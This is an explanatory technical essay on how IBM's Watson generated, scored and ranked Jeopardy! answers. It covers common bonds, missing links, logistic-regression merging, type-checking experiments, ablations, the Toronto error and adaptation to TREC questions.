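For each item in a Common Bonds clue, Watson took the 50 words that most often appeared near it as candidates, so a clue with three items could yield up to 150. It kept words that were missing from some of the lists because the researchers found that the right answer was often strongly linked to two of the items and only weakly to the third. They scored each candidate by multiplying its similarities to the items, which favours a word that fits all of them moderately well over one that fits a single item perfectly. For the clue "Spice, interrupted, Georgy", Watson chose "girls" with this method and the film title *Girl, Interrupted* without it.

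Chu-Carroll and colleagues tested the method on 139 unseen clues:

| | Without the method | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer among the candidates | 69% | 73% |
| Accuracy | 48% | 58% |
| P@70 | 62% | 73% |

Most of the gain came from better ranking. The method added the right answer to the candidate list for only six clues, while the rise in accuracy corresponds to about fourteen more correct answers. At least eight of the fourteen must therefore be cases in which Watson already had the answer but had ranked something else higher. The method produced candidates for 113 of the clues, and these included the right answer for 80, or 71%. (The paper prints 81%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

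The method failed mostly on clues with a more abstract link. "Modem, Quasar, Gestapo" are all acronyms, but people who write about modems rarely mention that. A resource that listed acronyms as a type could have helped. The method also proposed only single words, so it could not produce "things that sink ships" for icebergs, torpedoes and loose lips.

### Missing links

Chu-Carroll and colleagues estimate that about 20% of Final Jeopardy clues have a *missing link*, an unnamed thing that connects the clue to its answer. In one clue, contestants must name the year a war began, given that the Peace of Westphalia ended it in 1648. The missing link is the Thirty Years' War, and the answer is 1618. In the clue about George Mallory's body and Edmund Hillary, the missing link is Mount Everest, but the wording gives no hint that there is a link to find.

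To find the link, Watson first answered the clue normally and then looked through its own candidates. A missing link should be closely related to the clue but wrong as an answer. Watson judged relatedness from its search results, some of its passage scores and its scores for time and place. The main sign of a wrong answer was a combined type score below the average for all candidates. A low type score normally counted against a candidate, but here it helped Watson identify the link. The Thirty Years' War meets both conditions, since it is closely related to the Peace of Westphalia and is not a year. Watson then added the link to its search terms, searched again, and gave extra credit to candidates related to the link.

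This method failed when the link and the answer had the same type. One clue asks for the ship known for a 1912 rescue, whose wreck divers found in 1999. The answer is the *Carpathia* and the link is the *Titanic*, but the *Titanic* is also a ship, so its type score gave Watson no reason to treat it as a link rather than a possible answer. The method also didn't help when the clue's type word was "it" or "this".

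In a test on 1,112 unseen Final Jeopardy clues, Watson identified a missing link in 259, and more than 80% of those clues really had one. On those clues, the method raised the share whose candidate answers included the right one by 2.4 percentage points (about six clues) and accuracy by 1.5 points (about four clues), so chance could account for part of the gains. These clues were also harder than average, and accuracy on them was 5.5 points lower than on the full set. Human contestants get about 48% of Final Jeopardy clues right, roughly the level Watson had reached without special methods.

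Watson used only word sequences to generate and score candidates for common bonds. The final system left them out for missing links because they added nothing once the team had included PRISMATIC and Wikipedia's links.

### Large gains on few clues

The table compares database lookup with the two methods for unstated links. The database lookup figures come from tests by Wang and colleagues. The last column is the gain on the affected clues multiplied by their share of all clues.

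| Method | Clues it affected | Gain in accuracy on those clues | Gain over the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common bonds | Under 0.2% of all clues | 10 points | Under 0.02 points |
| Missing links | 23% of Final Jeopardy clues | 1.5 points | About 0.35 points, on Final Jeopardy only |
| Looking up detected relations | 13.6% of all clues | About 4 points | About 0.5 points |

If Common Bonds clues come as a full category of five, the category appears in fewer than one game in 40, and Watson would probably never have met it in a two-game match. Final Jeopardy is only one clue in 61, but everyone still in the game has to bet on it, so a small gain there can matter disproportionately. Type checking, by comparison, applied to most clues and added about five points.

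*Structured data and inference in DeepQA* describes the same trade-off between precision and coverage for structured sources in general. Ferrucci and colleagues published no separate figures for dates and places in 2010, writing that each scoring program deserved its own paper. They also warned that the effect of any one program changed as the team added others that overlapped with it. *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA*, by Gondek, Lally and colleagues, reports that by the end each candidate had 550 features, the scores and other measurements used in the final ranking.

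A narrow component did little harm on the clues it didn't cover, because it could leave the other scores to decide. Its main drawback was the time it took researchers. According to IBM's slides (2011), the team did not try to anticipate all questions and build databases for them, and structured sources provided background knowledge for interpreting text. By 2010 progress was slowing, which Ferrucci and colleagues attributed to the remaining problems being either very difficult or highly specialised. Common Bonds is an example of a specialised problem. Even if a component for it raised accuracy by ten points on the clues it covered, the team would have needed at least fifty such components to raise Watson's overall accuracy by one point.

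## How did Watson turn many scores into one confidence?

By its last stage, Watson had a few hundred candidate answers and a long list of numbers for each. Different people had written the programs that produced these numbers, so they had little in common. Some were probabilities, some were counts, such as how many of the clue's words appear in a passage, and some stood for categories, such as the kind of clue. Many were missing because, for example, a program that compares dates produces no number for a clue without a date. The last stage, called *final merging and ranking*, turned each list into a single confidence. Gondek and colleagues doubted that anyone could tune such a combination by hand, so a program learned it from past clues.

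### The first filter

Finding and analysing passages about a candidate takes a lot of computing, so Watson did it only for the most promising ones. It first ran checks that needed less computing, such as those for type and geography. A trained model combined the results into one score, and roughly 100 candidates passed the threshold.

This filter is "soft" because Watson kept the candidates that failed it. According to Ferrucci and colleagues, these candidates went straight to the final ranking with the scores they already had. A right answer with a poor type score could therefore still win, although it had less supporting evidence.

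Watson didn't have time even for this on the shortest clues. To have a chance to buzz, it also computed what Epstein and colleagues call a fast-path answer, which used no supporting passages.

### Several ways to read one passage

For each candidate that passed the filter, Watson repeated its text search with the candidate's name as a required term. *Retrieving Support to Rank Answers in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Zhang, Moschitti and Vu, 2025) takes a similar approach with newer methods and reports that searching for the question and answer together verifies answers more accurately than a standard search.

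Ferrucci and colleagues give the example of a clue that reads "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". The answer is Nixon, and one passage that Watson found reads "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". The passage contains both names, so it is possible evidence for either man. Watson had four programs for scoring a passage, which Agarwal, Murdock and colleagues (2012), in *Multi-dimensional feature merger for Question Answering*, describe:

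- **Passage Term Match** measures how many of the clue's terms appear in the passage, in any order. Rare terms count for more than common ones.
- **Textual Alignment** puts the candidate in place of the clue's focus and compares the order of the words.
- **Skip Bigram** looks for pairs of terms that are linked, or nearly linked, in the grammatical structure of both texts.
- **Logical Form Answer Candidate Scorer (LFACS)** compares the grammatical structures more strictly and gives a high score only when they match closely.

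Counting shared terms gives Nixon and Ford the same score, because both candidates have the same passage and the same clue. If anything, word order favours Ford, the wrong answer, since "Ford" comes before "pardoned" in the passage, just as "He" does in the clue. Comparing the logical forms separates them. The clue is in the passive, so "he" is the person who received the pardon. In the passage that person is Nixon, so Ford gets a lower score.

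LFACS was right here, but it is so strict that Watson could not rely on it alone. A passage saying that Nixon "received a pardon" on that date supports the answer just as well, but LFACS might score it poorly because the passage and the clue have different structures. Term matching would still score it well.

### Combining passages

A candidate might have one supporting passage or twenty, but the ranking model needs a fixed list of numbers, called *features*. Watson therefore reduced each program's passage scores to a single value in one of three ways. It could take the highest score, which suits a strict program like LFACS, since one clear statement of the answer is enough. It could add the scores up. Or it could use a *decaying sum*, which sorts the scores from highest to lowest and halves the weight each time:

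p₀ + p₁ ÷ 2 + p₂ ÷ 4 + p₃ ÷ 8 + …

Suppose one candidate has three passages that score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and another has five that each score 0.4. A plain sum ranks the second candidate higher, by 2.0 to 1.8. The decaying sum ranks the first higher, by 1.2 to about 0.78, because a few good matches count for more than many poor ones. Gondek and colleagues found that the decaying sum worked best for many of the passage scores.

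All three methods can miss whether a candidate's passages together cover the whole clue. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a clue about a Swedish tennis player, born in 1956, who won six French Opens and five straight Wimbledons. An article on Björn Borg probably gives his birth and nationality in one place and his titles in another, so each passage covers half the clue. A rival with two passages about French Open titles could get the same total, even though half the clue has no support. They instead kept a separate score for each term in the clue, combined those scores across passages, and only then summarised them. In a stripped-down Watson with LFACS as its only passage scorer, this raised accuracy on *Jeopardy!* clues from 52.2% to 57.3%, and P@70 from 64.9% to 71.3%.

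### Merging different names for one answer

Watson at first treated different names for the same answer, such as "John F. Kennedy" and "Jack Kennedy", as separate candidates. These candidates would compete in the ranking, and the evidence might be split between them. For example, if a clue asked for a president from Massachusetts, one passage might say that John F. Kennedy was president and another that Jack Kennedy came from Massachusetts. Watson therefore merged such candidates and then scored their combined evidence.

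Several programs looked for names to merge. One recognised different endings of the same word. Others used patterns, such as a surname matching a full name, or tables of alternative names that the team extracted from redirects and other pages on Wikipedia.

These programs sometimes merged things that were not the same, so it was important to choose the right name for the merged answer. For example, if the correct answer was "J.F.K.", Watson could merge it with "John F. Kennedy International Airport" and wrongly give the airport's name. The team therefore ranked the candidates once without merging them, then normally kept whichever name had ranked higher, assuming that the right name would have better evidence.

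Watson also merged a general answer with a more specific one. In a practice game, a clue asked what the Lady of the Lake gave King Arthur, and Watson answered "sword". When the host asked it to be more specific, Watson used a recorded link from "sword" to "Excalibur" to give the right answer.

### Comparing candidates within a clue

A type match means more if few other candidates have one. Watson therefore gave the model a second version of every feature, which shows how far a candidate's value is from the average for that clue:

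standardised value = (value − mean) ÷ standard deviation

Watson standardised a feature using its mean and standard deviation across all the candidates for one clue. Suppose there are 100 candidates, and a type feature is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If 50 candidates match, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each match has a standardised value of 1. If only one candidate matches, the mean is 0.01, the standard deviation is about 0.1, and its standardised value is almost 10. The model also kept the original value, because the two together worked better than either alone.

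A candidate's YAGO type score can be 0 either because the candidate is not in YAGO or because its types there have no clear relation to the clue's type word. To distinguish these cases, Watson added a *missing flag* for each feature, which is 1 if the program returned no result and 0 otherwise. The model could then learn whether absence from a source was a sign that an answer was wrong.

### The formula

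The team tried several kinds of model, including neural networks and decision trees, and consistently got the best results from *logistic regression*. It computes a candidate's confidence as follows:

f(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ

- x is the list of features for one candidate, and x₁ to xₘ are their values.
- m is the number of features.
- β₁ to βₘ are the weights, one for each feature. A positive weight means that a higher value makes the candidate more likely to be right, and a negative weight means the opposite.
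- β₀ is a constant, which sets the confidence when every feature is zero.
- e is the mathematical constant 2.718…
- f(x) is the confidence, which is always between 0 and 1.

The confidence is 50% when z is 0, about 88% when z is 2, and about 12% when z is −2. Training finds the weights that make f(x) best fit the known answers, with a penalty (regularisation) on large weights. The training set had about 25,000 past clues, which produced 5.7 million clue-candidate pairs, each with 550 features.

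The patent example in which a program confuses the state of Washington with George Washington shows how the formula can recover from an error. Suppose a clue asks for the state whose capital is Olympia. The text strongly supports "Washington", but the type check looks up the president, and no person is a state. "Oregon" passes the type check but has little support in the text. All the numbers here are invented, including a constant of −4:

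| Feature | Weight | Washington | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage match (0 to 1) | 7 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Type support (0 to 1) | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Type conflict (0 or 1) | −2 | 1 | 0 |

For Washington, z = −4 + 6.3 + 0 − 2 = 0.3, which gives a confidence of 57%. For Oregon, z = −4 + 2.1 + 1.5 − 0 = −0.4, which gives 40%. Watson would answer Washington, whereas a system that discarded every candidate with a type conflict would answer Oregon.

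The error still lowers Washington's confidence, which would be 98% with correct type scores, so Watson could stay silent on a clue it had solved. If the passage match score were below 0.8 instead of 0.9, Oregon would rank first.

The example also shows that the confidences for one clue need not add up to 100%, because the formula evaluates each candidate separately. With correct type scores they would be 98% and 40%. The confidence f(x) is also not strictly a probability. Wrong candidates outnumbered right ones by about 94 to 1 in the main phases, and the team counted each wrong one as half an example in training because that worked best. In an ordinary logistic regression, this weighting roughly doubles the estimated odds, so a true 50% chance would come out as about 67%. The weighting doesn't change the order of the candidates, but anyone using f(x) to decide whether to buzz would have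 to allow for it.

### Why support and conflict are separate features

The example has separate features for type support and type conflict, so each can have its own weight. A single feature running from −1 to 1 would have only one weight, so a conflict would lower z by exactly as much as a match raises it. But a match is usually weak evidence, since many wrong answers also have the right type, while a reliable conflict can be strong evidence. Watson's gender check also uses separate features.

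If the program often detects type conflicts wrongly, for example by confusing people with places of the same name, many right answers in the training clues will have a type conflict. Training will then give conflicts a weight closer to zero.

### Seven phases of ranking

Watson applied the formula repeatedly. Gondek and colleagues describe seven phases, each with its own trained models, and a later phase could use the confidence from an earlier one as a feature.

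| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Hitlist normalisation | Watson ranks all the candidates and keeps the best 100 |
| 2. Base | It ranks these again, with different weights for different kinds of clue |
| 3. Transfer learning | For rarer kinds of clue, a specialised model adjusts the result |
| 4. Answer merging | Watson merges different names for one answer and ranks again |
| 5. Elite | A new model ranks only the best five |
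| 6. Evidence diffusion | Some candidates receive evidence from related ones |
| 7. Multi-answers | Watson joins candidates if the clue asks for more than one thing |

Removing weak candidates makes the standardised values more useful, because they then compare each candidate with plausible alternatives instead of hundreds of weak ones. The elite phase narrows the field further, which helps because a feature that hardly separates good candidates from bad ones may still separate the best two.

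Watson had separate weights for different kinds of clue, including puzzles, multiple-choice questions, clues that ask for a date or a number, and clues without a type word, for which type checking is no use. Final Jeopardy clues differ enough from ordinary ones to need some adjustment, but there were too few past examples to train a good model from scratch. The transfer-learning phase therefore started from the base model's confidence and learned only how to correct it.

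Evidence diffusion handles cases where the text supports something closely related to the answer. One clue asks for the country that a traveller can reach by flying into Sunan International Airport. Most texts place the airport in Pyongyang and don't mention North Korea, so Pyongyang can win on text evidence even though it is a city. Watson could copy Pyongyang's scores to North Korea as extra features if three conditions held:

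1. North Korea had the right type and Pyongyang did not.
2. A database such as DBpedia, or a frequent pattern in text, linked the two, in this case by location.
3. The link was one that the team had listed in advance as suitable.

The third condition is a crude substitute for understanding the clue. Ideally, Watson would pass evidence along a link only if the link mattered to the question, but this rule ignored what the clue was about. For a clue asking which country ruled Pyongyang until 1945, Watson could wrongly strengthen North Korea as a candidate at the expense of Japan. This phase used structured knowledge for both the types and the link, and an error in either could send evidence to the wrong candidate.

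Gondek and colleagues measured how much these refinements improved on a single round of logistic regression. Adding standardised features raised accuracy by about half a point, which was not statistically significant. Better handling of missing values added 2.4 points, probably because many of Watson's programs applied to only a small share of clues. The extra phases and specialised models added another 1.6. The total gain was 4.5 points in accuracy and 5.9 in P@70. They gave no separate figure for evidence diffusion.

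### What happens when an ontology is wrong

An error in an ontology changes one or a few of the numbers that go into z, and other evidence can outweigh it. Training also sets the weights according to how useful each source was on past clues. If YAGO had been wrong more often, training would have given it smaller weights, without anyone having to find and correct the individual mistakes.

Cytoplasm was the right answer to the clue about the liquid that cushions a cell's nucleus, but its type evidence was weak. IBM's slides give it a score of only 0.2 for being a liquid, compared with 0.1 for "organelle". A rule that required at least 0.5 would have rejected it, whereas in DeepQA a low score contributes little to the total without ruling the answer out.

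Brown, Epstein and colleagues (2013), in *Tools and Methods for Building Watson*, tested how much Watson depended on its evidence scorers. Watson answered 71.1% of 3,508 unseen clues correctly with all 50 scorers, and 50.0% with none, when it used only the information from its first searches. Removing any single scorer never lowered accuracy by as much as one percentage point, and the drop was rarely large enough to distinguish from chance.

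The comparison fits independent errors, but several of Watson's type checks relied on the same name-matching step. If that step picks the wrong Washington, YAGO, the categories and the lists may all supply misleading scores. Training accounts for the average overlap among these sources, so three agreeing checks do not count as three separate pieces of evidence. But it cannot detect when all three have looked up the wrong entry for a particular clue. Watson also had checks that did not use this step, such as those based on words next to the candidate in a passage.

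### What the method cost

Learning the weights required thousands of clues with known answers, which *Jeopardy!* could supply after decades on the air. Brown and colleagues describe three sets of clues, one for the team to study, one for training and one for testing. Nobody on the team looked at the training or test clues, which made up most of the material, so that the results would show how Watson handled new clues.

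Each new or improved program changed the best weights for the others, so the team had to retrain the models to find out whether the program helped. By 2010 they had run more than 5,500 experiments, averaging 2,000 processor-hours each.

The large number of features was a problem for rare kinds of clue, because a model with many features and few examples can fit chance patterns in the data. The team's rule of thumb was one feature for every ten training clues, so using all 550 features takes 5,500 clues. A kind of clue that makes up 0.2% of the training set has only about 50 examples, enough for five features. Choosing the five features most closely related to right answers isn't ideal, because they may all measure the same thing. When the researchers first selected features by hand, they took only a few of the best type-checking ones to leave room for other kinds of evidence. They later automated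 the selection.

The weights are hard to interpret. Gondek and colleagues write that they can be read as measures of each feature's contribution, but this holds only within one model. Suppose type support has a weight of 1.5, and the team adds a second program that always returns the same score as the first. Weights of 0.75 for each program give the same confidences as before, as do 1.5 for one and 0 for the other. The first program's weight could therefore fall by half, or to zero, without the program becoming less accurate. Weights also depend on units, since a score on a scale of 0 to 100 needs a weight a hundred times smaller than the same score on a scale of 0 to 1. A weight of 1.5 for type support therefore doesn't measure how much types matter in general, and nobody could copy it into another system.

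### Evidence profiles

A person can't tell from a list of 550 scores why Watson preferred one answer. An evidence profile combines the scores into a few groups, such as location, passage support and source reliability. Argentina scored higher than Bolivia in these three groups on the clue about Chile's longest land border.

The formula allows this breakdown because z is a sum. In the invented example, Washington's z is 0.7 higher than Oregon's, with 4.2 of the difference coming from the passages, −1.5 from type support and −2 from type conflict. A developer can see that something is wrong, because a state should not have a type conflict when the clue asks for a state. The developer would then check which Washington the program looked up.

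Real profiles are less exact. When one phase feeds into another, an early confidence that already includes type and passage evidence becomes a feature in the later phase. Overlapping features create the same ambiguity as the duplicated program above, since training may credit a piece of evidence to one group or another. Ferrucci and colleagues offer the profiles only as a way for developers and users to "get a sense" of how Watson weighs its evidence.

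A profile can show that location favoured Argentina, but it does not give the lengths of the two borders, which are the reason the answer is right. A person would need the underlying passage or database entry to find them. The profile shows how the ranking came about, but it would look much the same if the scores were mistaken.

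## How much did type knowledge help, and why was it worse as a filter than as evidence?

IBM tested type checking by running Watson with and without it on clues the system had not seen. Using type checks as evidence raised accuracy by about five percentage points. Using them as a hard filter, which discards every candidate that fails a type test, lowered accuracy by about ten points, although the filter relied on a program that improved accuracy when Watson used its scores as evidence.

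### Four ways of handling types

Welty and colleagues ran 3,500 past clues through the version of Watson that played on television and changed only its handling of types:

- **No typing.** They switched off every type-checking component.
- **One component as evidence.** Watson used only IBM's older type recogniser, which knows just over 100 types, and the ranking model weighed its score with all the others.
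- **The same component as a filter.** Watson threw out every candidate that the recogniser did not label with the clue's type. This imitates type-and-generate, the older method of considering only candidates of the expected type.
- **All components as evidence.** Watson used its full set of fourteen.

They repeated the experiment on a stripped-down Watson whose only scoring programs were the type components under test. It otherwise ranked candidates mainly by search results. Every version started from the same candidates, and the top 500 included the right answer for 87% of the clues.

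| | Stripped-down: accuracy | Stripped-down: P@70 | Full: accuracy | Full: P@70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No typing | 50.0% | 63.4% | 65.5% | 81.4% |
| One component as evidence | 53.8% | 67.8% | 67.9% | 84.2% |
| Same component as a filter | 45.9% | 62.1% | 55.3% | 74.9% |
| All components as evidence | 58.5% | 75.0% | 70.4% | 87.4% |

All the differences within each column are statistically significant. (The sentence that introduces the experiment swaps the names of the two approaches and calls Watson's own method type-and-generate. The table and the discussion have them the right way round.)

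The full Watson system did 12.6 points better, or about 440 clues, with the recogniser as evidence than with it as a filter. The recogniser's type knowledge was the same in both runs, so the gap comes entirely from how Watson used it. Watson did worse with the filter than with no type checking.

Watson also needed type knowledge to meet its target of 85% P@70. It fell 3.6 points short without types and less than one point short with the old recogniser alone. That recogniser accounted for about half of the total gain in accuracy, although it covers only about 60% of clues, and Welty and colleagues found it consistently among the four best type components.

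The "no typing" runs still used some type information. The clue's type word was one of the search terms, so for a clue asking for a country, the search favoured passages containing the word "country". The 4.9 points are therefore the gain from adding explicit type checking to that search.

The filter also only imitated the older method. A real type-and-generate system searches for type labels in the text, which Watson's search engine could not do, and might have found some answers that Watson's search missed. One might also object that the older method could have used many sources of type information. Welty and colleagues reply that labelling the whole text collection with all of Watson's methods would take too much computing, and they ran the single recogniser both as a filter and as evidence to separate the effect of filtering from the effect of having more sources.

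### What a filter gains and loses

A type filter helps when it removes a wrong candidate that ranks above the right answer. It does harm when the program misreads the clue's type or mislabels the right answer, since either mistake is enough to eliminate it. If the program used type as evidence instead, the same mistake would only lower that answer's score.

The more accurate a system is without the filter, the more right answers the filter can reject and the fewer mistakes it can fix. The stripped-down Watson without type checking answered 50% of clues correctly and had the right answer lower on its list for another 37%. In the full system, the figures were 65.5% and 21.5%.

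These figures allow a rough estimate of what the filter did, assuming that it made mistakes and repairs at the same rates in both systems. The results then fit a filter that discarded the right answer on about 21% of the clues that Watson would otherwise have got right, and moved the right answer to the top on about 18% of the clues where it had been lower down:

| Share of all clues | Stripped-down | Full |
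|---|---|---|
| Lost because the filter removed the right answer | 10.7% | 14.0% |
| Gained because the filter removed wrong candidates | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| Net change in accuracy | −4.1 points | −10.2 points |

At those rates, the filter would break even in a system with an accuracy of about 40%. Below that, it would help.

During development, Welty and colleagues could not show experimentally that using types as evidence beat filtering by type until Watson reached about 50% accuracy. They attributed this to a lack of other evidence strong enough to overcome a type mistake, and concluded that type-and-generate is a reasonable choice for systems at 50% or below. All but the best system in the TREC evaluations fell in that range, including IBM's own PIQUANT, at about 33%.

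The published table only loosely supports the 50% figure. Its weakest system scored exactly 50% without the filter and four points lower with it. Welty and colleagues give no results for a weaker system, so the threshold rests on their experience with earlier versions of Watson and could differ for another system or type recogniser.

The filter lowered the full system's accuracy by 10.2 points but its P@70 by only 6.5. Together, the two measures imply that the filtered system was right on about 10% of the clues in its least confident 30%, compared with 28% for the system without type checking. Many of the clues that the system missed because of the filter must therefore have ended up with low confidence, probably because the remaining candidates had little support from the text. On an ordinary *Jeopardy!* clue, Watson could have declined to answer when its confidence was low.

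Some filters would lose far fewer right answers. By Kanayama's counts, discarding every candidate with a gender conflict would have lost only about one right answer in 400, but it would have removed less than 1% of the wrong ones.

### What YAGO, categories and lists each added

Kalyanpur and colleagues measured the YAGO, category and list components separately. They used 3,508 unseen clues and, like the 2012 experiment, both a full Watson and a simple version without other scoring programs. Each column shows accuracy with only the named type components switched on:

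| | None | YAGO | Categories | Lists | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple version | 50.1% | 54.4% | 54.7% | 53.8% | 56.5% |
| Full Watson | 65.6% | 68.6% | 67.1% | 67.4% | 69.0% |

Each component on its own was a statistically significant improvement over using none, but their gains overlapped heavily. In full Watson, the separate gains of 3.0, 1.5 and 1.8 points add up to 6.3, while the three components together gained only 3.4. Using the categories and lists as well as YAGO added only 0.4 points, or about 14 clues, which is too small a gain to distinguish from chance.

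Categories did best of the three in the simple version and worst in the full one. Their gain fell by two-thirds, while YAGO's fell by less than a third. One possible reason is that category names are ordinary English phrases, like the passages that Watson's other scorers compare with the clue, so those scorers may already have captured much of the same information. YAGO supplied information they could not easily reproduce, including when a candidate could not have the required type.

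In the full system, YAGO's 100,000 types added 3.0 points, and the old recogniser's hundred or so added 2.4. The two results come from different papers and slightly different sets of clues, so the 0.6-point gap is approximate, but the gain clearly did not grow in proportion to the number of types. The recogniser's types include most of the common ones, and name-matching errors affect a large ontology as much as a small one.

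The results also do not show how much of YAGO's 3.0-point gain came from formal reasoning, because Kalyanpur and colleagues report no run without the 200 disjointness statements or without the step that climbs the type hierarchy.

### Why the gains shrink

All fourteen type components together added 8.5 points to the stripped-down system and 4.9 to the full one. Welty and colleagues found that all of Watson's components, more than a hundred by their count, likewise added less to the full system, and they attribute this to overlap between components. For example, one scoring program counted how often the words of the clue appeared near a candidate in text. The type word is one of those words, so if "country" often appears near "Argentina", the program is already doing some type checking.

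A second cause is that a better system has fewer mistakes left to fix. Type checking could only help on clues where the right answer was on the list but not first, which was 37% of clues in the stripped-down system and 21.5% in the full one. The gain was about 23% of those clues in both systems. By this measure, the type components as a group lost no value when the other scorers were added, though the measure ignores how hard the remaining clues were. The Wikipedia categories did lose value, because their gain fell by a larger proportion than the number of fixable clues.

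### The Linked Open Data component

The team left the *Linked Open Data* component out of the final system because it added nothing. Linked Open Data is a collection of web databases whose entries link to one another, so a program can move from a film in one source to its director in another. The developers built special software to handle so many triples and used a statistical method to match names and type words. Kalyanpur and colleagues expected the component to improve with more sources.

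The component's accuracy in judging types was about 15 points below YAGO's, but that probably doesn't fully explain why it brought no measurable gain, since the ranking model could use quite unreliable scores. The component also shared DBpedia with the YAGO component, and much of what its other sources record about places, films and musicians is on Wikipedia as well. The rest of Watson avoided ontology alignment, but this component linked its sources through an intermediate ontology, which brought it closer to alignment than the other type components that Kalyanpur and colleagues describe. One failure cannot show that alignment is a bad idea, but in this case the extra work did not measurably help.

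### What an ablation can show

An *ablation* is an experiment that removes a component to measure what it contributed. When components overlap, the result depends on what else is in the system. Suppose two type checkers each correct the system's answers to the same 100 clues. Removing either one changes none of those answers, because the other still corrects them, but removing both makes all 100 wrong. Someone who tested only single removals would conclude that neither checker was useful.

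Brown and colleagues found that removing any single scorer from the complete Watson system lowered accuracy by less than one point, while Kalyanpur and colleagues found that YAGO added three points to a Watson with no other type components. These results are compatible because YAGO's contribution depends on which other components are present. The first result helps a developer judge whether Watson could now do without YAGO, and the second shows how much YAGO would help a system that had no other way to check types.

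Removing a whole group of related components, as Welty and colleagues did, avoids part of the problem. Components in the group can no longer compensate for one another's removal, though scorers outside the group still can.

An ablation is also a poor measure of how well a component does its own job. Even a perfect type checker might add few points of accuracy, because many wrong answers have the right type. So Kalyanpur and colleagues also tested type checking by itself, against judgments made by hand.

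### Toronto

The best-known mistake that came from treating types only as evidence is Watson's answer of Toronto in the category "U.S. Cities". The clue described a city with one airport named for a war hero and another for a battle. The right answer was Chicago, which has O'Hare and Midway.

Rashid (2011), in *IBM's Watson Wins in 'Jeopardy,' Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography*, summarises David Ferrucci's explanation on IBM's blog. Watson gave category names little weight because they "only weakly suggest" the kind of answer expected. It would have given US cities more weight if the clue itself had contained the words "U.S. city". Ferrucci added that the United States has several towns called Toronto, and that the Canadian Toronto has an American League baseball team.

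Watson had good reason to discount categories. In Roell's interview *The best books on Watson*, the journalist Stephen Baker, who followed the project for a book, gives the example of a category on American novelists with a clue about a masterpiece that features Holden Caulfield. The answer is *The Catcher in the Rye*, a novel rather than a novelist, so a program that insisted on the category would reject it. "U.S. Cities" is a much less ambiguous category. When a reply to a critical post in The New Atlantis (2011) defended Watson for discounting categories, the post's author answered that some categories are only hints, but that "U.S. Cities", in Final Jeopardy, clearly told contestants what type of answer to give.

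The clue refers to the answer only as "its", so Watson had to get the type from the category. Toronto is a city, but the "U.S." in the category rules it out. Any good geographic database records that Toronto is in Canada, so Watson probably didn't lack that knowledge, but it had no firm instruction to apply it here. Watson may also have matched the name to one of the American towns called Toronto, a confusion like the one between the two meanings of "Washington".

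Ferrucci's reasons explain why Watson did not rule Toronto out, but not why Watson ranked it first. Mind Matters' *Why did Watson think Toronto was in the U.S.A.?* (2019) objects that none of these reasons connects Toronto with the airports in the clue. The city's main airport is named after Lester Pearson, a prime minister who served in the First World War, which is at best a partial match. Baker thought Watson had probably failed to connect Midway airport with the battle. The second half of the clue is also hard to parse because it leaves out "airport" and "is named".

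Published figures for Watson's confidence differ. Rashid and Heussner (2011), in *Watson Takes Lead in Day 2 of 'Jeopardy! Match*, both report about 30%, citing IBM. Baker, quoted by Mind Matters, gives 14% for Toronto and 11% for Chicago. Either figure is far too low for Watson to buzz on an ordinary clue, and Baker writes that it would not have. If Baker's figures are right, the two cities were very close. In the ranking formula, confidences of 14% and 11% correspond to z values of about −1.82 and −2.09, so adding 0.28 to Chicago's z would have tied them, and even a modest weight on the word "U.S." could have changed the answer.

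The mistake cost Watson only $947. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014) explain in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* that contestants bet before they see the Final Jeopardy clue. Watson's small bet therefore could not have reflected doubt about Toronto, although Ferrucci presented it as a sensible response to low confidence. Watson was far ahead, with $36,681 to Brad Rutter's $5,400 and Ken Jennings's $2,400 according to IEEE Spectrum, and Rutter could have reached at most $10,800 by betting everything.

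IBM had worried more about embarrassment than money. Baker describes a project group called the "dumb team", whose job was to steer Watson away from foolish answers. The team considered having Watson say it didn't know when its confidence was low, but decided to let it guess.

Besides Toronto, Watson gave another answer of the wrong type in the match. It buzzed in on a clue that asked for an "art period" and said "Picasso". The New Atlantis lists this among more than a dozen odd responses and near misses, including "Dorothy Parker" for a clue about a book, *The Elements of Style*. The Picasso clue is better evidence of the drawback of soft typing than Toronto, because the clue stated the answer type and Watson was confident enough to buzz. Watson had the right answer on its list, but with a low probability.

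The errors from one match can't show how often soft typing fails, and they leave out the answers that a strict rule would have thrown away. Baker's example is a clue about the male rock star who sang "School's Out". A program that used a list of women's names to rule out answers would never consider Alice Cooper. The filter that Welty and colleagues tested would probably not have rejected Toronto either, if its label for the category was simply "city".

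## Did the approach carry over to other questions and to medicine?

DeepQA's developers meant it to handle more than one kind of question, and they tried it on two others. On the general-knowledge questions of the TREC evaluations, a few weeks of adaptation brought its accuracy close to its level on *Jeopardy!* clues. Medicine was harder. Adapted versions of Watson improved a good deal on medical quiz and exam questions, but the best of them still got more than half of a set of exam questions about patients wrong. The health-care products IBM sold under the Watson name had a worse record, and the documented reasons have little to do with ontologies.

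### The TREC test

In mid-2008, when DeepQA answered just over half of *Jeopardy!* clues correctly, IBM and Carnegie Mellon University ran it on the plainer TREC questions, and it answered only about 35% correctly. One likely reason is that DeepQA had learned from *Jeopardy!* clues how much weight to give each kind of evidence.

The researchers then made two changes. They added the parts of PIQUANT and OpenEphyra that work out a question's answer type and find phrases of that type in text, and left each with its own set of types. They also retrained the final ranking on TREC questions. They repeated the experiment in 2010, this time starting from a ranking model trained on *Jeopardy!* clues and adjusting it for TREC. Ferrucci and colleagues report these accuracies on TREC questions:

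| | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepQA before adaptation | about 35% | 51% |
| DeepQA after adaptation | over 60% | 67% |

PIQUANT and OpenEphyra had each scored below 50% on TREC, the task they were built for. The adapted DeepQA, which used parts of both systems, therefore outscored them.

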